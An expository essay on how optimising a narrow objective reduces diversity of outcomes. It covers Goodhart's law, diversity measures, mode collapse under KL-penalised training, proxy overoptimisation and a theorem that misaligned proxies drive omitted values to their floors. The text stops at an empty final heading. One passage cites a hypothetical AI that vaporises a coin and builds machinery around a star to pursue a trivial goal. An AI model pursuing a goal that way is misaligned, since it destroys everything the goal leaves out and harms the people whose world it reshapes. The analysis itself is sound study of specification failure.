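# How optimising a narrow objective reduces the range of possible outcomes

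## Objectives, proxies and ways to measure a range of outcomes

Optimisation means searching the available options for one that scores as high as possible on some measure. Companies optimise for profit, schools for examination results, and websites for the time visitors spend on them, while engineers write software that adjusts itself to raise a chosen number. A single measure leaves out much of what people care about, and optimising hard for it tends to have the side effect of leaving fewer kinds of result possible, or at all likely. Economists, ecologists and computer scientists have each studied parts of this effect, mostly under different names.

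A town council might want residents to read things they find useful or enjoyable. Nobody can count that, so the council ties the library's budget to the number of loans per year, which it can count. The number of loans becomes the library's objective, the quantity that people build or reward a system to increase. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that serves as the objective in place of what somebody really wants. To increase loans, the librarian buys forty copies of a popular thriller and removes the parish histories, because residents borrow the thriller every fortnight and a parish history only once in two years. Loans rise, but the range of outcomes, meaning the set of results that remain possible, weighted by how likely each one is, gets smaller. Residents who visit the library will probably borrow a thriller, and they can no longer borrow a parish history.

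### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement about proxies comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that a regularity observed in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He called this a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Such regularities tend to collapse because financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset, as McIntyre (2000) notes in a short history of the law. If a central bank controls the amount of money under one definition because spending used to follow it, banks can create assets outside that definition, and spending stops following the controlled amount.

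Most people know a later and much broader wording, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was referring to examination performance, and she drew on an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had already formulated a similar law. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), an earlier version of which he presented in 1974, he argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was meant to monitor. He gave the example of test scores. Once they become the goal of teaching, they become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the teaching gets worse. *Building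 Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats Campbell and Goodhart as independent discoverers, with Campbell first. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) warns that the label "Goodhart's law" now covers several distinct failures, and that writers have stretched it perhaps to the point of ambiguity.

Goodhart's law concerns the loss of information in the proxy, as when loan counts stop tracking whether the library serves its readers. Campbell's law adds damage to what the proxy is meant to measure, and a loss of variety is one form that damage can take. Neither law is specifically about range, which can shrink even when the proxy stays accurate. Even if loan counts did track the average resident's satisfaction, the librarian would still clear the parish histories, because the three people who loved them barely affect the average.

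### Three things that can narrow

When people complain that optimisation makes everything the same, they may mean the outputs of one system (the books one library lends), the variety across a society (the books all libraries lend), or the future states that somebody can still bring about (the books any librarian could put back on the shelves later). One of these can increase while another decreases, and many arguments go wrong by switching from one meaning to another.

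Suppose three towns each have a library that lends two genres in equal amounts, and no genre appears in more than one town, so the region has six genres. The towns then adopt the same purchasing software, and each library now lends the same four genres. Variety has doubled within each library but fallen from six genres to four across the region.

The range of possible future states can differ just as easily from present variety. If a library sells a unique manuscript collection to buy a broad new stock, it offers more variety today, but no later librarian can undo the sale. A library that lends only thrillers and stores everything else in the basement offers little variety now, but it keeps almost all its future options.

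### Measuring spread: entropy and the effective number

Suppose thrillers make up 60 per cent of a library's loans, romances 30 per cent and histories 10 per cent. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread, multiplies each share $p_i$ by its natural logarithm, adds the results and flips the sign:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \approx 0.31+0.36+0.23 = 0.90$$

An entropy of 0.90 is hard for most readers to interpret, so ecologists take its exponential, about 2.45, which is called the effective number. Three genres with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent are as spread out as 2.45 equally popular genres would be. If the shares move to 90, 9 and 1 per cent, the effective number falls to 1.43, while a simple count of genres stays at three.

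Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that effective numbers can also be compared by ratio. Going from two equally common kinds to four doubles the score, and going from four to eight doubles it again.

The shares don't measure how different the kinds are from one another. Three near-identical thriller series with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent also come to 2.45. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an older scheme that splits diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). Entropy depends on variety and balance, but measuring disparity requires some definition of the distance between categories.

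### Measuring difference between texts

Researchers usually measure the distance between texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine distance compares the directions of two lists, giving 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The average pairwise distance is the mean of these distances over all pairs. If three book summaries lie at distances of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 from one another, the average is 0.6.

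The measure is simple and popular, but it has the known defect of levelling off as the number of different kinds of text grows. In a large collection made up of equally common and completely unlike kinds, the expected distance between two texts drawn at random is 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and only 0.875 with eight.

Su and colleagues tested this measure and twenty others. They built sequences of five datasets in which only variety, only balance or only disparity increased, and checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. Average pairwise distance did fairly well on artificial data, but its correlation with the true order fell by roughly half on sentences from Wikipedia, and they advise against using it. I'd treat that advice with some caution because the result depended on the embedding model. With one alternative model, the measure did reasonably well on both variety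 and balance. None of the measures isolated just one of the three components.

The Vendi score, which Su and colleagues rank as the second-best general choice after a measure called Graph Entropy, combines similarity with the effective number. The user first picks a function that gives each pair of items a similarity, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. For $n$ items these values fill an $n \times n$ table $K$. The score is

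$$VS=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, a set of non-negative numbers that sum to one and play the part that shares played above. Two texts with similarity 0.5 have eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, so their Vendi score is about 1.75. At similarity 0 the score would be 2, and at similarity 1 it would be 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves the link to the simpler measure: if different kinds are completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues equal the shares, and the library's 60, 30 and 10 per cent give 2.45 once more.

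The measured variety of a set of texts depends on the similarity function. A function that compares words and one that compares meanings can give different results for the same texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that in stories by one language model, variety of wording rose after training while variety of meaning fell.

### Measuring whether repeated attempts help

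Where a computer can check an answer, there is a more practical question: does trying again help? For a program that writes code, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that the model Codex solved with probability 0.17 per attempt. Ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 0.84. On a much harder problem, with a probability of 0.005 per attempt, a hundred attempts raise it to about 0.39. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the paper's 164 problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2 per cent with a hundred.

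In practice nobody knows $p$, and inserting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what fraction of all possible groups of $k$ contains a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four attempts, one of them correct, and $k=2$, this formula gives 0.5, while the simple formula gives 0.44. The difference shrinks as $n$ grows. For 50 correct attempts out of 200, an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the two formulas give 0.95 and 0.94 at $k=10$. Both require the attempts to be independent. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), some users violate this condition by counting the test cases of a single submission as separate attempts.

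Pass@k reflects range when it is averaged over problems, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) does. For example, if model A always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while model B solves each half the time, both have an average pass@1 of 0.5. With ten attempts, A's average is still 0.5, while B's is above 0.99. Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied temperature, which spreads a model's choices more widely as it increases. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Still, pass@k is only an indirect measure of variety, because ten different correct programs score the same as ten copies of one correct program.

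### Counting reachable states

The measures so far describe results that already exist. For the future, it is natural to count reachable states, which are the situations that an agent or person can still bring about from the current one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$, in its simplest version, as the highest probability of ever getting from $x$ to $y$ under any way of acting.

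Suppose a library owns three irreplaceable manuscripts and can keep or pulp each one. It can reach eight combinations at first, four after pulping one manuscript, and only one after pulping all three. Krakovna and colleagues average the loss of reachability over all states, so the penalty is 4/8 for pulping one manuscript and 7/8 for pulping all three. They average because a cruder test, which checks only whether the agent can return to its starting state, gives the same penalty for one manuscript as for three. (Their example compares breaking one vase with breaking a hundred.) The averaged penalty depends on how finely someone divides the world into states, and it gives every state equal weight.

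### Three terms from language-model training

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. A base model is one that developers have trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text a user gives it, and its continuations vary about as much as its training data would suggest.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, its stages were fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

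A KL penalty is a term in the training objective that penalises a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the model as it stood before that stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure this shift. If the reference gives three answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and the trained model gives them 90, 9 and 1, the divergence is about 0.23. The developer chooses the weight of the penalty, and some leave it out.

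### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

A higher value on these measures is not necessarily better. The output of a program that prints random letters has high entropy but is useless. Optimisation is meant to remove wrong answers, so a system that does this well will produce less variety than it did before. The loss of variety is a problem when acceptable or valued alternatives disappear as well.

The effective number of kinds of answer can fall without any loss of variety among the correct ones. Suppose a model answers a geometry problem sixteen times. Before training, four answers are correct and use algebra, four are correct and use a diagram, and the other eight are wrong in eight different ways, so the effective number is 8. If all sixteen are correct after training, eight by algebra and eight by diagram, the effective number drops to 2, but the correct answers are as varied as before. If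 all sixteen are correct and use algebra, the effective number is 1, and the model has lost a valid method as well as its mistakes.

Karouzos and colleagues make this separation on real models by measuring diversity first over all answers and then over only the correct ones. The portion of the loss that persisted among correct answers ranged from under 10 per cent on one set of programming problems to 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. Whether a fall in total diversity reflects harm or quality control therefore depends on the task. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds quality into the measure itself by extending the Vendi score with a quality score for each item.

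The same distinction applies to future states. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that breaks a vase on its shortest path with a robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, but the omelette requires breaking the eggs, while the first robot could have gone around the vase and taken slightly longer.

Geometry problems and omelettes are easy cases because everyone can agree on what counts as success. Karouzos and colleagues could separate the two kinds of loss on only six of their fifteen tasks, the ones with answers that a program can check. Short stories, political questions and a town's reading have no agreed answer to check against, so somebody has to judge which alternatives were worth keeping. In the library's case, those who set the budget may not be the people who miss the parish histories.

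## Why maximising a score concentrates outcomes

### Optimisation as hitting a small target

Some writers define optimisation in terms of how much it narrows the range of outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, measures an optimiser by how small a target it hits. The method needs a ranking of all possible outcomes and some way of counting them. To get the optimisation power in bits, one divides the total number of outcomes by the number that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then takes the logarithm to base 2.

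Suppose a library can choose among 1,024 purchasing plans, and eight of them tie for the most loans. Ending up with any of those eight counts as 7 bits of optimisation, because they make up 1/128 of the possibilities. Hitting one outcome in a million takes about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that qualify, so on this definition stronger optimisation always means a smaller set of results.

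*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by how a system moves rather than by how improbable its outcome is. It describes an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of end points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still converges on 1.414. Another is a crew building a house from a blueprint. If a visitor removes a wall overnight, the crew puts it back the next day.

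Neither definition implies much about how varied the good outcomes are. The librarian exerts 7 bits whether they choose the same plan every year or rotate through all eight. Flint gives a similar example of a growing tree. Cutting off branches will probably change its final shape, but it still grows to full size.

Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the more serious problem that a score in bits measures how improbable the wanted result was, so it can leave out almost everything the optimiser destroyed along the way. An AI whose only goal is to stop a particular coin from landing heads can score no more than about one bit, because a tossed coin fails to land heads half the time anyway. It gets the same score even if it vaporises the coin and then surrounds a star with machinery to keep checking that the coin is gone.

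A task can take more bits of optimisation power and still require less effort. One commenter compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. Only two strings alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, so producing one takes 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Far more strings encode a pleasant song, so producing one takes fewer bits, although it is much harder for a programmer. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string would be harder for a process that could only test random strings.

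By definition, an optimiser excludes low-ranked outcomes. Whether it also excludes some outcomes that rank equally high depends on the objective and the search method.

### Why an average score never requires variety

Most systems that learn from a score try to raise its average. If a program recommends option $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that option scores $R_i$, the average is

$$J=\sum_i p_i R_i$$

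An average score can't exceed the highest individual score, so always choosing the same top-scoring option achieves the maximum. If thrillers score 1 and romances score 0.9, recommending each half the time gives an average of 0.95, while recommending only thrillers gives 1. If both score 1, every mixture of the two also averages 1, so a mixed list scores no higher than thrillers alone.

Maximising a score concentrates outcomes when each result is scored separately. Developers of language models usually score answers this way. The effect may not hold when the score applies to a whole collection. For example, a library that counts how many different residents borrow something each month might do best with a mixed stock, because the fortieth copy of a thriller reaches nobody new.

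### The optimum under a KL penalty

Adding a KL penalty gives the problem a single best solution. Write $p_0(y)$ for the reference model's probability of answer $y$, $R(y)$ for its score and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. The objective is

$$F(p)=\sum_y p(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

and the distribution that maximises it is

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

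where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula for $p^*$ gives $R(y)=\beta\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $p_0$ and leaves

$$F(p)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The quantity $\beta\ln Z$ doesn't depend on $p$. The divergence is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the unique maximiser.

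Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)}=\frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)}\times e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the base model's odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on the difference in their scores divided by $\beta$.

### A worked example

Suppose a recommendation program starts by recommending genres in proportion to the library's loans, which are 60 per cent thrillers, 30 per cent romances and 10 per cent histories. If all three genres score the same, the exponential factor is 1 for every pair of genres, and the shares stay the same whatever the value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't increase the share of histories, even though they score as well as thrillers.

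A rare good answer can still become more common in absolute terms. Suppose nine in ten of the program's original suggestions are titles that don't exist, and real thrillers, romances and histories make up 6, 3 and 1 per cent. If training rewards every real book equally and removes nearly all the invented ones, histories rise from 1 to almost 10 per cent, and thrillers from 6 to almost 60. *SAGE* (2026) calls this neglect of rare but correct answers "low-density suppression". The name is a little strong for the exact optimum, which multiplies the probabilities of histories and thrillers by the same factor, so histories remain one-sixth as likely as thrillers.

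Now let histories score 0.1 more than the other two genres.

| Penalty weight β | Thrillers | Romances | Histories | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.45 |
| 1 | 59.4% | 29.7% | 10.9% | 2.49 |
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 25.6% | 23.2% | 2.80 |
| 0.05 | 36.6% | 18.3% | 45.1% | 2.82 |
| 0.02 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 94.3% | 1.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% | 1.00 |

At $\beta=0.02$ the gap in scores is five times $\beta$, and $e^5$ is about 148. The weight of histories therefore rises from 0.1 to 14.8, while the other two genres have a combined weight of 0.9, so histories make up about 94 per cent of the total weight.

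The effective number rises before it falls because the extra score goes to the rarest genre. If thrillers had scored 0.1 more instead, the spread would have shrunk from the start, and at $\beta=0.02$ the effective number would be 1.03.

### Why common settings specify a concentrated target

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that even perfect training would often produce output with very little variety, because the distribution that maximises the objective (the target distribution) often has very little variety itself. "Mode collapse" is the usual name in machine learning for diversity collapse, a large fall in the variety of a system's outputs.

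Developers commonly set $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for departing from the base model, to about 0.001. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the base model and one scores 0.1 more, the higher-scoring answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other in the target distribution. Where a computer marks answers right or wrong, all the right ones score the same, so their relative odds stay as they were under the base model. If one correct method was fifteen times as likely as another under the base model, it is still fifteen times as likely in the target distribution.

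When two answers differ in both score and base probability, $\beta$ determines which is more likely in the target. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer scores 0.75 and another scores 1.0, but the base model produces the lower-scoring one nearly seven times as often. The two are equally likely in the target when $\beta$ is about 0.132, and a lower $\beta$ favours the higher-scoring answer. For thrillers and histories in the table, the probabilities are equal when $\beta$ is about 0.056.

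Reversing the direction of the penalty might seem to help. The usual version, called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own answers. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, and researchers often call it "mass covering" because it heavily penalises a model that stops producing something the reference model produces. With forward KL, the target becomes

$$p(y)=\frac{\beta\,p_0(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

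where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equal scores give equal denominators, so the base odds survive here too. Unequal scores concentrate the distribution more gently. With histories 0.1 ahead and $\beta=0.02$, they take 82 per cent instead of 94, and the effective number is 1.78. At $\beta=0.001$ they take 99 per cent.

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that both directions tend to put the target's probability on a single high-scoring region when $\beta$ is low and correct answers score equally. With equal scores, though, this depends on the base model already being lopsided. A base model with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent keeps an effective number of 2.45.

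One test suggests that training can concentrate output further than its target does. Researchers rewarded a small language model equally for answering 1 or 2. With an ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. Under the formula for the target, both numbers should have survived unless the base model overwhelmingly favoured one.

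### How training can favour answers that are already common

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trace collapse to maximising the average score itself, without any penalty. Their explanation covers how training proceeds as well as where it ends. In their model, the program holds one adjustable number for each option, and its probabilities are the exponentials of these numbers, rescaled to sum to one. Training continuously moves the numbers in the direction that raises the average score fastest.

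Let $a_i$ be the advantage of option $i$, meaning its score minus the current average. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Training multiplies each option's advantage by that option's current probability. If two options are equally good, training therefore strengthens the more common one faster, which makes it even more common.

Suppose the program recommends thrillers 60 per cent of the time, romances 30 per cent and invented titles 10 per cent. Both real genres score 1 and invented titles score 0. The average score is 0.9, so each real genre has an advantage of 0.1. Multiplying that advantage by each genre's share gives 0.06 for thrillers and 0.03 for romances, so the logarithm of the ratio of thrillers to romances initially grows at a rate of 0.03, even though both score the same. If we solve the equation forward, the ratio rises from 2:1 to about 10:1 by the time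 invented titles have fallen to 0.1 per cent.

This result depends on the invented titles. In Sinha and colleagues' equation, every advantage is zero if all options score the same, and the ratios stop changing, although they write that their argument doesn't depend on unequal rewards. The good options can score equally, as long as some other option scores lower. As the invented titles disappear, the advantages shrink and the drift slows, so romances vanish completely only in the limit of endless training.

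The paper also includes an experiment on a grid with two end points, A and B, worth the same reward. Thirty-five paths lead to A and seven lead to B. The researchers trained a program with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and added a bonus for entropy. The program found both end points early on, so a lack of exploration can't explain why nearly every run went to A by the end. As a remedy, the researchers propose dividing each score by how often its outcome occurs. This is one of several algorithms that change the target distribution.

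The theorem is weaker as a claim about training with a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues correctly say that such a penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse, but it can do so permanently. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies a related model that divides answers into good and bad. The probability of a bad answer goes to 0 or 1 without a penalty, but with any $\beta$ above zero it settles in between, where the effects of the reward and the reference model balance. This equilibrium concerns only the split between good and bad answers, so a model could reach it while producing only one kind of good answer.

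### Why a probability above zero isn't enough

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same exponential formula. They train one model to plant mistakes in mathematical reasoning and another to find them, and penalise both for moving away from their starting points. An exponential is never zero, so the optimum leaves some probability on every option the base model could produce, which they describe as avoiding mode collapse.

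With finite scores and any $\beta$ above zero, thrillers keep some probability, but it can be too small to matter. If histories score 0.1 higher than thrillers and $\beta=0.001$, the share of thrillers is about $2\times10^{-43}$, so in practice no reader will receive one. Even at $\beta=0.02$, ten recommendations in a row will all be histories more than half the time.

### When the score is wrong

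In the examples so far, a high score means a good result. When the score is an imperfect proxy, optimising it can concentrate outcomes on a bad result. The damage depends on where the proxy errs and how hard somebody optimises it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows this with a five-output model small enough to calculate exactly.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
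|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates d and e, which the base model rarely produces, while Proxy B overrates a, which the model produces half the time. Before any optimisation, the average true quality is 0.31.

One method Wahi examines is best-of-n, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With proxy A, true quality peaks at 0.68 with eight candidates, and the method returns the excellent output c about 55 per cent of the time. With a thousand candidates, at least one is almost certain to be e, so the method returns e in about 99 per cent of cases and true quality falls to 0.10. With proxy B, eight candidates are enough for the method to return the worthless output a more than 99 per cent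 of the time, and true quality is about 0.003.

The KL-penalised optimum behaves similarly. With proxy A, true quality peaks at 0.67, then drops to 0.40 at $\beta=0.05$, the weakest penalty Wahi tried. The effective number at that point is 2.84, only slightly below the base model's 3.14, so anyone monitoring only variety would have missed most of the damage. As $\beta$ shrinks further, e dominates and variety disappears too. With proxy B, true quality declines from the start.

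Wahi also includes a restricted method, a rough stand-in for changing a model's prompt, which can only tilt the probabilities towards one end of the list, a or e, by a limited amount. With proxy A it ends at a true quality of 0.60, because it can't shift enough probability onto e. With proxy B it ends at 0.04, because the overrated output is near the starting point. The numbers are invented rather than taken from a language model. The example shows that limits on optimisation can fail when the error lies near the starting point, but not how often real proxies have errors there.

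The same problem applies to a KL penalty, which limits how far a model moves but not in which direction. In another of Wahi's examples, a base model produces three worthless outputs equally often, and a proxy scores one of them 1 and the others 0, so it overstates the average quality by 0.33. Raising the share of one of the correctly scored outputs to 70 per cent requires a divergence of 0.28 and reduces the overstatement to 0.15. Raising the share of the overrated output to 40 per cent requires a divergence of only 0.013 and increases the overstatement to 0.40.

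## What happens to qualities the objective leaves out

Wahi's proxies do damage because they give some outputs the wrong score. A proxy that is right about everything it covers can also do damage if it leaves out something people value. An accurate count of loans, for example, doesn't measure whether anyone still looks after the parish histories. The histories disappear because they compete with thrillers for shelf space. If they needed no space, staff time or money, the librarian would have no reason to remove them.

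Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this competition. The model represents a state of the world as a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute that a person values. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The person's true utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible, where $C$ is a cost function that rises with every attribute. Raising one attribute therefore leaves less room to raise the others.

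The person can change the world only through a machine. They give it a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J<L$, and that increases with each of them. The machine then changes the world continuously, staying within the budget, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value or grows without limit. The model puts no other restrictions on how the world changes along the way.

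### Why missing attributes fall to their floors

The paper's first theorem is that if the machine's changes settle at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state.

The optimisation stops only when every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If diversity of content is missing and still above its floor, for example, the machine can lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This raises the proxy value, since the loss of diversity doesn't lower it. The same argument applies to every other missing attribute.

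The proof doesn't depend on how much the person values diversity. Even if they valued it ten times as highly as revenue, the machine would still give up all of it for a tiny increase in revenue. Optimisation leaves each attribute missing from the objective with only one possible final value, however many it could have taken before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the final state isn't necessarily bad.

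### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers build their proxy from revenue and engagement quality alone. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. It also eventually falls with every other pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

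The paper shows curves rather than a table of values, so the starting point and arithmetic below are an illustration added here. The minimum value of every quality is zero. Revenue and engagement rise together, while diversity and well-being fall together.

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
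| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table. Between the first two rows, the system gains 8 units of proxy and loses 4 units of diversity and well-being, which is a good exchange. Between the next two, it gains 4 and loses 8. In the last step, it loses the remaining 2 units and the proxy rises by 0.14. Because the budget depends on squares, reducing an attribute that is already low frees very little of the budget, but the system still reduces it because doing so raises the proxy slightly.

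Optimising a narrow proxy can therefore make things more balanced for a while. If the four values are treated as shares of their total, their effective number rises from 2.9 to 4, then falls to 2. A designer who checked only the early results would find that the system had improved.

### When the loss has no limit

In the table the total can't fall below 14.14. The second theorem gives the exact condition for losses of any size. For every level of true utility $u$, the set of states that satisfy $C(s)\le 0$ and have a true utility of at least $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction either violates the constraint or brings true utility below $u$. The condition doesn't include the floors.

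Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if the following guarantee does. Take any $u$, any missing attribute, and any continuous proxy that rises with each of its attributes and omits at least one. Then there is some number $B$ such that, if the missing attribute's floor is below $B$, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or lower. (If the proxy only returns to near its maximum from time to time, utility drops that low again and again but may recover in between.)

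The size of the loss therefore depends on the floors. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the budget is $2^x+2^y\le 20$. With a floor of zero for beauty, the machine raises happiness to 4.25, and the total is also 4.25. If the floor were −10, the machine would give up ten more units of beauty to raise happiness by 0.07, to 4.32, and the total would fall to about −5.7.

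The recommender, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define it, does not meet the conditions of the second theorem, although they write that it does. The square of diversity counts against the budget, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. The recommender would stop at zero however low the minimum allowed value was. The example supports their claim that utility eventually declines, but not their claim that the loss can be unlimited.

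They also describe a common situation in which the compactness condition holds. It relies on what they call sensitivity, the amount of utility that an attribute adds per unit of budget. If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, trades that were worthwhile at first become harmful later. (The formal version also requires utility and cost to be sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and the cost of an extra unit never to drop below some positive amount.)

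### Strong pay for one task

Economists had studied a similar problem with employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, built a model that can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. A job usually contains several tasks, and strong incentive pay for one draws effort away from the rest.

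Suppose a librarian willingly works forty hours a week for a salary and doesn't mind how those hours are split between lending books and cataloguing manuscripts. If the council adds a bonus for each loan, every hour moved from cataloguing to lending earns the librarian more. Even a small bonus might lead the librarian to spend all forty hours on lending. A council that can't measure cataloguing may therefore do better to pay no bonus, even though it can count loans perfectly.

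A council can restore the balance this way because the librarian will do unmeasured work without a reward. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model only optimises its proxy. Multiplying the proxy by a tenth would not change the machine's behaviour, because the same states would still score highest.

### When leaving something out does less harm

Four assumptions drive the result, and the recommender's numbers give an idea of how much each one matters.

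In the model, lowering an attribute is assumed always to free resources. This assumption fails when an attribute left out of the proxy supports one that is included. Suppose unhappy users leave, so that revenue cannot exceed twice the level of well-being. Full optimisation now ends with revenue at 6.0, engagement at 7.5, well-being at 3.0 and diversity at zero, for a total of 16.4. The machine keeps well-being only as high as revenue requires, and diversity still falls to zero because nothing in the proxy depends on it.

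Higher floors help more. If a law or a company rule kept diversity and well-being from falling below 4, the same optimisation would end at a total of 19.7 out of a possible 20. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, recommend something similar for algorithms that affect people, arguing that where people disagree or try to cheat, setting boundaries can be more robust than optimising, unless too many people push against the boundaries. Somebody would still have to notice when well-being dropped below 4, though this may be easier than measuring it well enough to include in a proxy.

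If a system starts with spare resources, optimising a narrow objective can leave the total higher than it was at the start, even after the omitted qualities are gone. Suppose a recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 2. Its total is 6, and it uses only 10 of its 100 units of budget. It could use the other 90 to raise revenue and engagement without reducing diversity or well-being, which would bring the total to 17.6. If it then kept going until diversity and well-being fell to zero, the total would drop to 14.1, still more than double the starting value.

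The loss can also be small when the proxy includes what matters most. If revenue and engagement each counted five times as much as diversity or well-being, fully optimising the proxy would reach a total of 70.7 out of a possible 72.1, but diversity and well-being would still be zero. Whether this counts as a success depends on the weights, and a user who mainly wanted diverse content would choose different weights from the advertising department.

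### When optimisation ends below its starting point

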